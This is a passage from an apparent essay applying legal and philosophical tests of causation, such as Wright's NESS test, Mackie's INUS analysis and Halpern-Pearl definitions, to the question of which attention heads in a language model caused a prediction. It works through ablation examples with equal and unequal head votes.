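Their paper shows that the old wording lets any fact count as a necessary element of a sufficient set. If a set $N$ is sufficient for a fire, then so is $N$ together with any other fact $C$. This makes $C$ trivially a necessary element of the larger set, because removing it leaves a different set. In an example of Wright's, a woman who carelessly starts a fire has a pink ribbon in her hair. The ribbon is a necessary element of the set "her fire, dry wood and the ribbon" only in this trivial sense. The new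 wording requires an element to be necessary for the set's sufficiency. It excludes the ribbon because her fire and the dry wood are sufficient without it.

Another of their objections applies to both wordings and to Mackie's definition. Let $N$ again be sufficient for a fire in someone's basement, and let $B$ be the fact that the owner is wearing a blue shirt. The complicated fact "either not $B$, or $N$" is true because $N$ is true, but it does not guarantee a fire, because it would also be true if the owner were wearing another colour and nothing had burned. Adding $B$ rules out the first alternative, which leaves $N$ and therefore the fire. The two facts together are thus sufficient for the fire, and the shirt is necessary for their sufficiency.

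Fumerton and Kress respond by also requiring that the other conditions in the set contain no part, such as $N$, that is sufficient alone. In a language model, it is simpler to decide in advance what can be a member of the set. If the members have to be outputs of individual heads, a condition such as "either head 50 was off, or heads 1 to 5 voted for 'Paris'" cannot be used to bring in an irrelevant head, because the condition is not the output of any head.

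### Why every member must have been present

Wright uses the word "existing" in his definition to require that every condition in the "if" part of the causal law, and the effect in its "then" part, actually occurred on that occasion. Otherwise almost anything could be a cause of anything it is capable of causing. Suppose someone drops a lit match on a bare stone floor, where it goes out, and an unrelated short circuit burns down the house. The match and a pool of petrol on the floor would together have been enough to burn it down. If sufficient sets could include petrol that was not there, the match would be a cause of the fire.

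Wright also uses this requirement to exclude a fire that reaches a house after another fire has destroyed it, because the relevant law requires that there is still a house to burn. For attention heads, this means that a set may contain only votes that the heads actually cast on this text, not votes they would have cast if another head had been ablated.

### Strict, strong and weak necessity

Part of the confusion about these tests comes from the word "necessary". Wright, G'sell and Ferey (2016), in their *Introduction* to a symposium on causation and liability, distinguish three meanings. A condition is strictly necessary if the effect can never occur without it, as an ordinary fire can't occur without oxygen. It is strongly necessary if the effect would not have occurred without it in this particular situation, which is the but-for test. It is weakly necessary if it belonged to a set of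 existing conditions that was sufficient for the effect but would not have been sufficient without it, which is the NESS test.

Mackie's short circuit is not strictly necessary, since houses burn down for other reasons, but it is strongly necessary if nothing else would have set this house on fire. When two fires join and either alone would have burned the house down, each fire is only weakly necessary.

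Weak necessity still rules some conditions out. Wright and colleagues contrast it with what they call weak sufficiency, which requires only that a condition belong to some sufficient set of existing conditions. Every fact passes that test, including the pink ribbon, since you can add any fact to a set that is already sufficient.

### Two versions of the NESS test

Braham and van Hees distinguish a weak and a strong version of NESS. In the weak version, a factor is a cause if it is a critical member of some sufficient set of actual conditions, meaning that the set would not be sufficient without it. The other members may be superfluous. In the strong version, the factor must belong to a minimal sufficient set, in which every member is critical. These labels are unrelated to weak and strong necessity.

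In their example, three walkers, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Any two of them could lift it, but all three do, while a child picks up twigs nearby. The set of Ann, Ben and the child is sufficient, and Ann is critical in it, so she passes the weak test even though the child is superfluous. Ann and Ben form a minimal sufficient set, so Ann also passes the strong test. By the same reasoning, Ben and Cal pass both tests. The child fails both because removing the child never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

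The two versions pick out the same causes if adding another actual condition to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. A factor that passes the strong test also passes the weak one, because every member of a minimal sufficient set is critical. The converse needs a short proof.

Suppose $c$ is a critical member of a sufficient set $S$, which has finitely many members. Go through $S$ and remove any member that the rest can do without, one at a time, until nothing more can go. The set that remains, $M$, is sufficient, and every member of it is critical, so it is minimal. Now suppose that $c$ is not in $M$. Then all the members of $M$ are also in $S$ without $c$:

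$$M \subseteq S \setminus \{c\}$$

If $c$ were not in $M$, then $S$ without $c$ would still contain $M$ and would be sufficient, because adding members to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. But $c$ is critical in $S$, so $S$ without $c$ is not sufficient. Therefore $c$ is in $M$, which is a minimal sufficient set.

The proof fails if an added condition can work against the outcome. Suppose the trunk takes 3 units of force to lift. Ann lifts with a force of 3 and Ben with a force of 1, but a dog jumps onto the trunk and adds a load of 1. The trunk just rises. Without Ben it would have stayed on the ground, so he is a but-for cause of the rescue.

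Suppose we test whether a set is sufficient by imagining that everyone outside it is absent. Ann alone is then sufficient. The set of Ann, Ben and the dog is also sufficient, and Ben passes the weak test because he is critical in it. But this set is not minimal, because Ann and Ben could lift the trunk without the dog, and Ann could then lift it without Ben. No minimal sufficient set contains Ben, so the strong test wrongly implies that he did not contribute. This mistake can't arise with the weak test, because a but-for cause is always critical in the set of everything that was present.

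Braham and van Hees avoid the problem by counting a set as sufficient only if the outcome follows whatever everyone outside the set does. Adding members to a sufficient set then never makes it insufficient, since an outcome that was guaranteed whatever the others did is still guaranteed after some of their actions are fixed. Ann is no longer sufficient alone, because the dog might jump on while Ben does nothing. Ben isn't sufficient alone either, but the two together are sufficient whether or not the dog jumps. They form a minimal sufficient set, so Ben passes both tests.

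An experiment that ablates every head outside a chosen set treats the other heads as absent. This is harmless if those heads could only have voted for the winning prediction, because their absence is then the worst case for the chosen set. If some of them vote against it, the weak and strong tests can disagree, as they do about Ben.

### Do causal laws make the test circular?

A sufficient set has to guarantee the effect, so NESS seems to require a deterministic world. Fumerton and Kress imagine that someone plants a bomb in your house with a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, and it explodes. No earlier conditions guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb is not a NESS condition for the destruction of the house, although it obviously helped to cause it. This is a serious objection to NESS as a general theory of causation but not much of a problem for language models. The logits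 follow from the text and the model's weights by arithmetic, and if the program samples a token, the random number can be added to the set.

Their charge of circularity is more fundamental. A rapid fall in a barometer is a reliable sign of a storm but does not cause it. They also discuss a ship that can't reach its port because a collapsed bridge blocks the river. A second bridge, further along the route, has also collapsed. Given the laws of nature and the ship's position, the second collapse guarantees that the ship will not arrive, so it is part of a set that is sufficient in this sense. Wright denies that the second collapse was a cause, because the ship never reached that bridge.

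Fumerton and Kress argue that Wright can defend this verdict only by requiring causal sufficiency, not just sufficiency under the laws of nature. But if the test is meant to explain what causation is, it can't rely on an unexplained idea of causal sufficiency, because that would be "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation".

Wright replied in 2001 that he had always meant causal sufficiency. The conditions in the "if" part of a causal law are causally relevant to the effect in the "then" part, but not the other way round. In his view, people learn such laws through observation and experiment. They can therefore know how fires spread before they ask what burned down a particular house, so they can apply the test without already knowing the answer.

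This seems right as a defence of using the test, but it doesn't define a causal law without mentioning causes. Wright has claimed that such a definition is possible, though he and his colleagues acknowledge that others have questioned the claim. He returned to his critics in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011) and again in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* (2024), where he answers the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Moore rejects accounts that treat particular cases of causation as instances of general laws and thinks we simply recognise causation when we see it. Wright objects that this relies too much on intuition, especially Moore's own.

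The charge of circularity has little force when the NESS test is applied to attention heads, because a researcher who asks which heads caused "Paris" is not trying to define causation. The program fixes the order of calculation, with the heads' outputs computed before the logits, and the margin formula shows how votes combine to choose a token. This formula serves as Wright's causal law, and researchers can derive it without the NESS test.

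### Where the two accounts agree and differ

The table separates Mackie's full 1965 analysis from the same analysis without its fourth requirement, which is much closer to NESS.

| | Mackie's 1965 analysis | Without the fourth requirement | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the factor be needed within a sufficient set? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must every member of that set have been present? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
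| Can a factor that is sufficient alone be a cause? | Yes, if no sufficient condition without it was present | Yes | Yes |
| Can a factor be a cause if a sufficient set without it was also present? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two fires join, and either was enough | Neither is a cause | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| One fire destroys the house before another arrives | Only the fire that destroyed it | Only the fire that destroyed it | Only the fire that destroyed it |
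| Must the effect have a sufficient condition whenever it occurs? | Yes | Yes | No, only on this occasion |
| How does the account treat background conditions? | As part of the causal field or as members of the set | As part of the causal field or as members of the set | As members of the set |

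## Equal votes: is every head a cause?

In the "Paris" example, the quota is five, so any five of the seven heads form a minimal sufficient set. The number of ways to choose five heads from seven is

$$\binom{7}{5} = 21$$

A minimal set that contains head 1 takes its other four members from the remaining six heads, so the number of these sets is

$$\binom{6}{4} = 15$$

Head 1 is critical in all 15, so it passes the NESS test, and by the same count so does every other head. The weak and strong versions of the test agree here because the only other sufficient sets, the seven sets of six heads and the full set of seven, each have at least one vote to spare and so have no critical member.

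Each of the seven heads fails the fourth requirement of Mackie's 1965 analysis, because six of the 21 minimal sets do not include it. So no head is a cause under Mackie's analysis, whereas every head is a cause under NESS, which starts from the same 21 sets.

### Seven polluters and 26 mills

Wright's 1985 article uses a case with exactly these numbers. According to Wikisum's *Wright*, a set of anonymous notes on the article, seven defendants each discharge one unit of pollution, and five units are necessary and sufficient for the injury. Wright counts every unit as a cause because each completes a sufficient set with four others, and the two extra units do not affect that set's sufficiency. The notes apply the same reasoning to an election in which a candidate needs 51 of 100 votes and gets 70.

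Extra units could have mattered if they had preempted the sufficient set, that is, stopped it from producing the injury, as a fire does when it burns down a house before another fire arrives. Wright says the surplus discharges into the polluted creek in *Warren v. Parkhurst* reinforced the sufficient set and did not preempt it. The surplus votes in the "Paris" example also reinforce the sufficient set. Heads 6 and 7 raise the margin from 0.5 to 2.5 without changing the votes of heads 1 to 5.

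The creek case is weaker support than it looks. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, the trial judge, Kellogg (1904), wrote of the 26 mill owners: "No one defendant caused that injury; all of the defendants did cause it." This could mean that each owner was one cause among many, or that only the group was a cause. Kellogg also described each owner as contributing his part to the stench, and he expected that a later hearing could determine how much damage each had caused, which favours the first reading. But he didn't have to choose between the two, because he was ruling only on the owners' objection that the complaint gave no grounds for suing them together, before anyone had proved the facts.

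Kellogg did not say whether the injury would have been the same with 25 mills. Wright thinks it clearly would have been, but acknowledges that the court never said so. Removing one mill would also presumably have made the stench slightly weaker, just as removing one head lowers the margin. The case is good authority for counting contributions that would have done almost nothing alone, but less clear authority for counting contributions that were not needed for the injury.

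The appeal in *Warren v. Parkhurst* provides a better example. Bartlett (1906) upheld Kellogg's decision and quoted an English judge, who said that one wheelbarrow left on a path may cause no appreciable inconvenience but a hundred may cause a serious one, and that none of the hundred owners can defend himself by saying that his own did no damage. Presumably 99 wheelbarrows would have been a serious inconvenience too. But the judges had a practical reason for treating everyone alike, because the plaintiffs wanted an order to stop the nuisance, and an order against one person would have achieved nothing.

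### All seven or none

The stronger argument for counting every head as a cause is symmetry. Because the votes are equal, any test that depends only on the votes and the quota must count either all seven heads as causes or none of them. If none is, "Paris" has no cause among the heads, even though everything else in the model put "Lyon" ahead by 4.5.

Braham and van Hees call the corresponding result for their three walkers clearly unsatisfactory, since it would mean that nobody who lifted the tree trunk helped to rescue the jogger. Their example also helps answer the suspicion in the Wikisum notes that people want to modify the but-for test because they don't want wrongdoers to escape blame. Nobody did anything wrong in the rescue, but it still seems false that none of the walkers contributed.

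Someone might object that the heads are not alike, because they may be in different layers. Suppose heads 1 to 5 come before heads 6 and 7. Once the first five have voted, "Paris" has all the votes it needs, so perhaps the other two are too late to be causes. The same question comes up in the Wikisum notes about American presidential elections, where people on the West Coast may still be voting when one candidate already has enough support to win.

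Neither attention head is too late, because the model compares the logits only after adding all seven votes. Later layers could still reverse a lead in the middle of the model, so that lead doesn't settle the prediction.

The symmetry argument does leave one escape. Perhaps the seven heads together caused "Paris", but none of them did so individually.

### Is only the group a cause?

Both the but-for test and the standard Mackie applied in 1974 to our ordinary idea of causation support this view, because the group was necessary in the circumstances and no single head was.

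A group could be a cause even if none of its members is, because groups often have properties that their members lack. Seven people together can be too heavy for a lift even though none of them is too heavy alone. Likewise, seven heads together can be enough for "Paris" even though no single head is. So even if the seven heads together caused the prediction, it doesn't follow that head 1 caused it.

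The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer held a more general version of the view. As Wright and Puppe (2016) explain in *Causation*, he thought that the cause of an effect is, strictly speaking, the entire set of conditions sufficient for it, although people often use the word for whichever condition came last. This would apply to every effect, whether or not it is overdetermined. The short circuit in Mackie's house would then be only part of a cause of the fire. Anyone who calls the short circuit a cause therefore needs another reason to deny that head 1 is a cause.

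A bigger problem is deciding which group was the cause. "Lyon" would have won if all seven heads had been removed, or any six, five, four or three of them. It would also have won if an eighth head with no vote had been removed along with the seven. Two American treatises on tort law apply the but-for question to groups, and Wright objects that this test lets anything become part of a cause, because you can add it to a group that already passes.

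The obvious repair is to require that the group contain no unnecessary members. The group of seven then fails, because removing any three heads is enough to make "Lyon" win. The groups that pass are the 35 possible groups of three. The defender could instead look for the smallest groups that were enough for "Paris", but those are the 21 groups of five, so this method doesn't pick out the group of seven either.

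The defender can recover the group by collecting every head that appears in at least one of the 21 groups of five, but that amounts to using the NESS test to decide which heads belong. There is then little difference between saying that head 1 belongs to the group that caused "Paris" and saying that head 1 was one of the causes.

### Two definitions from computer science

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation using a model whose equations state how each variable depends on others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) explains a version in which something is a cause if the effect would depend on it under some contingency, even one that did not occur. The contingency counts only if the effect would still occur under it, and also if only part of it held, as long as the candidate cause keeps its actual value.

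For head 1, a suitable contingency is that heads 6 and 7 are absent. "Paris" then has exactly five votes and would lose without head 1. The contingency meets the restriction, because restoring head 6 or head 7 only gives "Paris" more votes. Head 1 is therefore a cause, and so are the other six.

Halpern reaches the same verdict about an election won 11–0. If five of the voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive. Each of the 11 voters is therefore a cause of the victory, although Halpern adds a separate measure of responsibility, which is lower for each of them than it would be in a 6–5 win.

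A researcher can apply this definition by ablating heads 6 and 7, then head 1. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton proposed a similar test for courts, in which you remove other factors until the outcome only just occurs and then remove the candidate. Wright objects that the test would count the poison in Mary's tea as a cause of her death even though she was shot before she drank it, because her death depends on the poison once you remove the shot. This is a good objection to the general test, but it doesn't affect the seven heads, since all of them actually voted.

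Halpern has also proposed a modified definition that gives a different verdict on single voters. Dyrkolbotn (2017) sets it out in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. A group of variables is a "complex cause" if it meets two conditions:

1. Changing the whole group would prevent the effect, while any other variables that you choose to hold fixed keep their actual values.
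2. No smaller part of the group meets the first condition.

You can now suppose that heads 6 and 7 were absent only if they belong to the group you are testing. Removing head 1 alone leaves six votes and removing two heads leaves five, which is still enough for "Paris". The smallest groups whose removal prevents "Paris" therefore have three members, and they are the same 35 groups as before. Head 1 belongs to 15 of them but is not a complex cause by itself. Under the same definition, any six voters in the 11–0 election form a complex cause, and a single voter is only part of one.

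The modified definition has a reasonable motive. Heads 6 and 7 did vote, so it is not obvious why head 1's status as a cause should depend on what would have happened if they hadn't. Dyrkolbotn notes that holding other variables at their actual values keeps the imagined situation as close as possible to the real one. The definition also handles some cases of preemption simply. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause.

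This argument works better against the earlier definition than against NESS. In the NESS test, we can leave heads 6 and 7 out of a set without supposing that they were absent. Heads 1 to 5 all voted, and their votes were enough for "Paris" whether or not heads 6 and 7 voted too.

The disagreement about single heads is also smaller than it looks. Dyrkolbotn treats every member of a complex cause as a cause, because he uses "cause" for anything that contributed to the outcome. He points out that calling something "part of a cause" doesn't explain how a contribution differs from a proper cause, if it differs at all. On his reading, the modified definition counts all seven heads as causes, as NESS does.

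Groups of three are useful for finding which ablations would have changed the answer, and groups of five for finding which votes were enough to produce it. Since there are only seven heads, every group of three shares at least one head with every group of five, so ablating any three heads leaves no sufficient set intact.

### Can a head explain an answer that didn't depend on it?

A different objection is that citing head 1 seems to add nothing to an explanation of the answer. Someone who asks why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Lyon" wants to know what the answer depended on. It did not depend on head 1, because the model would have answered "Paris" without it.

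Lawyers use this thought, but Wright and Puppe argue that it concerns responsibility, not causation. Courts may decline to hold a defendant responsible for an injury if something for which nobody was responsible would almost certainly have caused it anyway. Wright and Puppe call this the "no worse off" limitation and say people often confuse it with the but-for test. On their view, it excuses someone who did cause the injury. A person could therefore accept the thought and still call head 1 a cause, but this doesn't show that head 1 explains anything.

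*INUS Conditions and Justification* (Brandon, 1995) offers a more direct reply through an example. A multiple-choice test has six questions on each principle of logic, and a student shows mastery of a principle by getting at least five right. No single question is necessary, so a student could argue that each one isn't worth answering, but a student who skipped all six for that reason would fail. Each correct answer belongs to five of the six minimal ways of passing, and the sensible policy is to get as many right as possible.

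The argument for leaving out head 1 has the same limit, because it works only when the explanation still includes the other six heads. You could make the same argument about any one of the seven, but you can't leave them all out and still explain why "Lyon" lost.

The objection is right that a complete explanation doesn't need all seven heads. Given the rest of the model, the votes of heads 1 to 5 are enough to guarantee "Paris". But an explanation using heads 3 to 7 would be equally good, so leaving two heads out of an explanation doesn't show that they weren't causes.

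### Disagreements about the network and about the word "cause"

There are $2^7 = 128$ ways to ablate some, all or none of the seven heads. In the example, 29 of them give "Paris" and 99 give "Lyon". People can agree on all 128 results, the size of every vote and the quota, and still disagree about whether head 1 was a cause. Further ablations of these heads would not settle the disagreement, so for the purpose of understanding the network, it is about the word "cause".

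Wright would probably resist this conclusion. In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, he argues that all our causal language rests on one core sense of causation, which the laws of nature determine. If he is right, some of these definitions misdescribe that core sense, so the dispute is about more than a choice of words. Even then, the dispute would not change what anyone should expect the model to output after an ablation.

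Other disagreements are about the network, and experiments can help settle them. Researchers might disagree about whether the votes are equal, or whether the other heads' votes stay the same when one head is removed. They might also disagree about whether a head voted on the original run or would have voted only after another head was ablated. The answers can change which heads pass each test.

The choice of word still has practical effects. If a researcher reports that head 1 is not a cause, a reader may conclude that it is safe to remove. The same claim would be equally correct about heads 2 and 3, but removing all three would change the answer. It is clearer to say that all seven heads contributed and that the model could have lost any two of them. Wright's 2001 version of his test defines when a condition "contributed to" a consequence. If the report has to use the word "cause", it seems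 better to apply it to every head, because saying that none of the seven is a cause suggests that they had nothing to do with the answer.

### When "Paris" would have won without the heads

Even with equal votes, every head fails the NESS test in one case, when the rest of the model already puts "Paris" ahead and no head votes for "Lyon". The seven heads still add a vote of 1 each, but "Paris" would win without any of them.

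| Lead from the rest of the model | Votes needed | Minimal sufficient sets | Sets containing head 1 | Does head 1 pass the but-for test? | Does head 1 pass NESS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" by 6.5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Lyon" by 4.5 | 5 | 21 | 15 | No | Yes |
| "Lyon" by 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 1 | No | Yes |
| "Paris" by 0.5 | 0 | 1, with no heads in it | 0 | No | No |

In the last row, the empty set of heads is already sufficient. No larger set contains a critical head, because "Paris" wins whichever heads you remove. Both of Halpern's definitions give the same result. Halpern describes a forest fire that would have started spontaneously even if lightning had not struck and an arsonist had not dropped a match. In his model, neither the lightning nor the match was a cause, because no change to them would have prevented the fire.

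This verdict can seem arbitrary. Between the last two rows, the rest of the model shifts by 1 logit, and all seven heads stop being causes. The heads themselves have not changed, and in the last row they still supply 7 of the 7.5 logits by which "Paris" wins.

The verdict makes sense if the question is which heads were needed to make "Paris" win, given everything else the model did. In the last row the answer is none, but it may change if the researcher counts other components as voters too. Suppose the lead of 0.5 comes from five MLPs that each add 1 vote for "Paris", while the remaining non-head components together favour "Lyon" by 4.5. If the MLPs count as voters, there are 12 votes and the quota is five again. Head 1 and any four of the other voters form a minimal sufficient set, so head 1 passes. It failed before only because the researcher treated the MLPs' votes as given.

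The choice of reference value can have the same effect, even in the original example. All seven heads pass there if their votes of 1 are measured against zero. Suppose the researcher instead measures each vote against that head's average contribution on ordinary text, which is 0.7. Each vote then falls to 0.3, and the rest of the model now favours "Paris" by 0.4.

"Paris" still wins by 2.5, but no head passes the test. Using zero as the reference value tests whether these heads had to contribute anything for "Paris" to win, whereas using the average tests whether they had to contribute more than they do on ordinary text. They did not have to contribute more than that.

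## Unequal votes: when a small head fails the test

All seven heads in the "Paris" example pass the NESS test because their votes are equal. If votes differ in size, a head can vote for "Paris" and still fail.

Suppose for now that no head votes for "Lyon". Let the quota $q$ be the exact lead that the votes have to make up, which was 4.5 in the original example, and let a tie go to "Paris". Take a head with vote $w$ and a set of other heads whose votes total $t$. The head and the set together are sufficient for "Paris" if $t + w$ is at least $q$. The head is critical among them if the others fall short without it, which means that $t$ is less than $q$. A head therefore passes if and only if some set of other heads has a total in the range

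$$q - w \le t < q$$

This range, the head's window, is as wide as the head's vote. In the original example, each head's window runs from 3.5 to 4.5. The votes of four other heads total 4, which is inside the window, so every head passes. The weak and strong versions of NESS agree here because no head votes for "Lyon".

The criterion also determines whether ablating a head can ever change the answer. If a set's total falls in the head's window, a researcher can ablate every head except that set and the head itself, and "Paris" will then win with the head and lose without it. If the head fails the criterion, ablating it never changes the answer, whichever other heads the researcher has already ablated.

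### Votes of 4, 4, 4 and 1

Suppose there are four heads, with votes of 4, 4, 4 and 1, and the quota is 8. "Paris" wins by 5. The small head's window runs from 7 up to, but not including, 8. The small head fails because the large heads can only total 0, 4, 8 or 12, and none of these is in its window. Each large head passes because its window starts at 4, and one other large head supplies 4.

If the rest of the model favours "Lyon" by 8.5 instead of 8, the small head's window starts at 7.5 and ends just below 8.5. Two large heads total 8, which is inside that window, so the small head now passes the test, though its output is the same as before.

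A change of half a logit has given the small head, which previously had no role, the same role as the large heads. Any three of the four heads are enough for "Paris" and no two are, so each head belongs to three of the four minimal sufficient sets. Indices of voting power would also rate all four equally.

Other quotas show the same switching:

| Quota | Small head's window | Total of large heads in the window | Does the small head pass? |
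|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 up to 3 | None | No |
| 4.5 | 3.5 up to 4.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 8 | 7 up to 8 | None | No |
| 8.5 | 7.5 up to 8.5 | 8 | Yes |
| 12 | 11 up to 12 | None | No |
| 12.5 | 11.5 up to 12.5 | 12 | Yes |

This is a threshold effect. The large heads' totals go up in steps of 4, and a vote of 1 can make a difference only if the quota is at most 1 above one of those totals. The effect is familiar from weighted voting, where some voters have more votes than others. Zick, Skopalik and Elkind cite earlier work showing that changing the quota can significantly alter a voter's power.

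Braham and van Hees accept this kind of verdict for a committee with a quota of 51. Members with 35, 20 and 15 votes support a harmful proposal, and two others with 15 votes each oppose it. The 35 and 20 votes together are enough to pass it, but neither is enough with only the 15 added, so the supporter with 15 votes made no causal contribution. If one of the opponents had switched sides, that supporter would have been a cause, because 35 votes and two 15s reach the quota, while 35 and one 15 fall one vote short. Braham and van Hees call this a matter of luck and suggest that the supporter may still deserve blame, because the harm was foreseeable. The possibility of blame makes the verdict easier to accept for a committee, but we don't blame attention heads.

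### Should the size of the other votes matter?

The small head arguably should fail the test when the quota is 8, because any set of heads that includes it and is enough for "Paris" is still enough without it. The pink ribbon failed for the same reason.

But the ribbon added nothing to the fire, whereas the small head added 1 to the total that decided the answer. Adding to the total was the main reason for counting all seven equal heads as causes, and that reason applies to a vote of 1 whether the other votes are 1 or 4.

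The verdict also depends on how the other votes are divided among heads. Suppose four heads with votes of 1 replace one of the large heads. The total is still 13 and the quota is still 8. One large head and three of the new ones now total 7, so the original small head's vote brings them to the quota and it passes. It seems wrong that whether this head helped produce "Paris" should depend on whether 4 other logits came from one head or four.

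Tiny differences between the large votes can have the same effect. If they are 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 instead of three 4s, the two smaller ones total 7.9, which falls in the small head's window. A researcher who can't measure votes to within 0.1 can't tell whether the small head passes.

### Wright's answer

Wright deals with this problem by changing how the test describes large contributions. In a variant of his 26-mill example, only two parties make the 26 discharges. It takes 15 units to cause the injury, and one party discharges 15 while the other discharges 11. The larger discharge is sufficient without the smaller one, which is not sufficient alone. The smaller one therefore fails the test if a set must include all of a party's discharge or none of it.

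Wright thinks the result should be the same whether two parties or 26 made the discharges. He therefore forms a set from the smaller party's 11 units and 4 of the larger party's. The 11 are necessary for the sufficiency of this set, because 4 units alone would not have caused the injury. The larger party's other 11 units reinforced the set and did not preempt it.

Wright also gives a version without numbers, in which the larger discharge is included in the set only as "at least large enough" to complete it. He applies this version to two cases, *Anderson*, in which fires merged, and *Corey v. Havener*, in which two motorcycles roared past a wagon and frightened the horse. The courts did not require proof that each fire or each motorcycle was necessary or independently sufficient. If one motorcycle was loud enough to frighten the horse and the other was not, the quieter one was still a cause,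 because it was necessary in a set that included the louder noise only as "at least" a certain loudness. He objects that Stapleton's test, which removes only whole factors, would not count the quieter motorcycle as a cause.

For the four heads with a quota of 8, the set could consist of the facts that one large head voted 4, another voted at least 3, and the small head voted 1. These facts guarantee a total of at least 8. Without the fact about the small head, they guarantee only 7, so the small head passes the test.

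### Why every positive vote now passes

The same method works for every head with a positive vote, however small, as long as the quota $q$ is positive and the votes total at least $q$. Let $V$ be that total, and let $w > 0$ be the head's vote.

If $w$ is at least $q$, the head is sufficient on its own. It is also critical, because removing it leaves the empty set, which guarantees a total of only 0.

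If $w$ is less than $q$, the other heads total $V - w$, which is at least $q - w$. Describe each of them as voting at least a fraction $f$ of its actual vote, where

$$f = \frac{q - w}{V - w}$$

Since $f$ is between 0 and 1, all these descriptions are true. Together they guarantee a total of $q - w$ from the other heads. With the head's own vote of $w$, the guaranteed total is exactly $q$, which is sufficient. Without the head, the guaranteed total is below $q$, so the head is critical and passes the test.

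In the example, $f$ is 7/12. Each large head votes at least 7/3 (about 2.33), so the three together contribute at least 7, and the small head supplies the last 1.

Weaker descriptions can make irrelevant facts look like causes, as "either not $B$, or $N$" did for the blue shirt. Weakening "this head voted 4" to "this head voted at least 3" can't make an irrelevant head look like a cause in this way. If the small head's vote were 0, adding it to a set whose guaranteed total was below 8 would leave that total below 8. So the method avoids this problem if the test allows "at least" descriptions of votes but no other weakened facts.

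Another worry is that the test becomes too easy to pass. In a model with 144 heads, a vote of 0.001 would count as a cause. Wright would accept this, because his proposed rule for courts includes any causally relevant part of what happened, "no matter how minimal". His position seems right, but it means that readers learn little from a list of causes unless it includes the size of each vote. As before, no head passes if "Paris" would have won without any of them.

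### Can you divide a head's output?

Wright insists that "at least" states a fact and is not just a choice of words, because a fire of at least a certain size really existed. A critic might reply that this is easier to accept for the polluters than for attention heads, because sewage comes in separable amounts. A mill can discharge 4 units in the morning and 11 in the afternoon, but a head produces its whole output at once, and no part of its vote of 4 is a separate event.

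A set that contains "at least 3" doesn't require the head's vote to be made up of separate units. Someone who weighs 80 kilograms weighs at least 50, even though no particular 50 kilograms of their body makes this true. The objection would be a good one against a set that contained "3 of the head's 4 units".

A stronger objection is that some contributions cannot be divided, so an "at least" description of them may be irrelevant to the test even if it is true. Braham and van Hees seem to treat the votes in their committee as indivisible blocks, since they never divide the 35 votes. If they did, the proposal would have 70 separate votes in favour, and the member with 15 votes would be a cause.

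They do divide contributions in another example. One firm pours 2 litres of a toxin into a river, another pours in half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. They treat this as five discharges of half a litre, any two of which are enough. The smaller firm's discharge therefore counts as a cause, even though it was too small to kill the fish alone and they would have died without it. They acknowledge that this assumes amounts of toxin can be treated as if they were different actions.

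The difference between the committee and the river may be justified, because a member with 35 votes must cast them together, whereas a firm can discharge any amount. A head is more like a firm. Its vote varies with the text because its attention weights and the contents of the residual stream vary, and nothing in the model restricts the vote to 4 or 0. The vote seems limited to those two values only because the researcher chose to ablate whole heads.

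If a researcher does want to divide a head's output, the simplest way is to scale it. Let $a_h$ be the output, $r_h$ the reference value, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1. Replacing the output with

$$r_h + \lambda(a_h - r_h)$$

gives the head a vote of $\lambda w$, if the scale used in normalisation stays fixed. With the quota at 8, the researcher could set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for the three large heads, which would leave them with 7.2 votes. "Paris" would then win with the small head and lose without it. Later layers might respond to the scaled outputs, so the researcher should make the change only in the final sum.

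The set satisfies Wright's rule that every condition in it must have existed, even though the large heads did not produce these scaled outputs in the original run. The condition for each large head is only that its vote was at least 60% of its actual vote, which is true. The experiment tests whether votes of that size were enough for the prediction.

You can divide a list of numbers in many other ways, but some are useless for this purpose. For example, you could split an output with a vote of 4 into one list with a vote of 10 and another with a vote of −6. Scaling avoids this because each portion supports the same tokens as the whole output, in the same proportions.

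Dividing the output by position is less arbitrary, because a head's output is already a sum of one term per position. But the model determines the sizes of these terms, so the small head may still fail. If one large head's vote is made up of 3 from one position and 1 from another, that 3 plus another large head's 4 makes 7, and the small head passes. If the vote is made up of 2 and 2, no combination falls in the window, and the small head fails.

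The choice between the two versions of the test should depend on the reason for asking. A researcher who wants to know whether ablating the small head could ever change the prediction needs the whole-head test, which shows that with a quota of 8 it could not. For deciding whether the head helped to produce "Paris", the "at least" description seems better, because the winner depends on the total and not on how many heads supplied it.

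### When small heads pass anyway

The two versions usually agree when there are many heads of different sizes. To see why, we can start with no heads, or with a group of heads that are each larger than the tested head and together total less than the quota. We then add the other heads that are no larger than the tested head, one at a time. Each step is at most the tested head's vote, and the window is as wide as that vote, so the total can't jump over the window. The tested head passes if there are enough of these votes to bring the total up to the window.

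Suppose three more heads with votes of 1 join the four in the example, and the quota is still 8. One large head and the three new heads total 7. The original small head brings the total to 8, so it now passes the test.

This method finds every head that passes. If a set of other heads has a total in the window, its members with larger votes than the tested head form a suitable starting group, and adding the rest brings the total into the window. The head with the largest vote therefore always passes, because you can start from an empty group and add any of the others.

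A head can fail the test only if the smaller votes can't fill the gaps between the totals of the larger ones. Ten larger heads form 1,024 groups. If their votes add up to 20 and no two groups have the same total, the average gap between totals is about 0.02. A head with a vote of 0.1 would then probably pass. It is more likely to fail if the larger votes are nearly equal, because many groups then have almost the same total, which leaves wider gaps between the others. The gaps are also wider near 0 and near 20.

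When one head is strong enough to reach the quota alone, the other heads often fail the test. They pass only if their combined votes could also reach the quota. If the strong head has a vote of 10 and the quota is 8, seven other heads with votes of 1 all fail, but eight would all pass. Wright's two polluters have the same structure, so his "at least" description makes the most difference in a model that relies on one strong head.

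### The cost of checking

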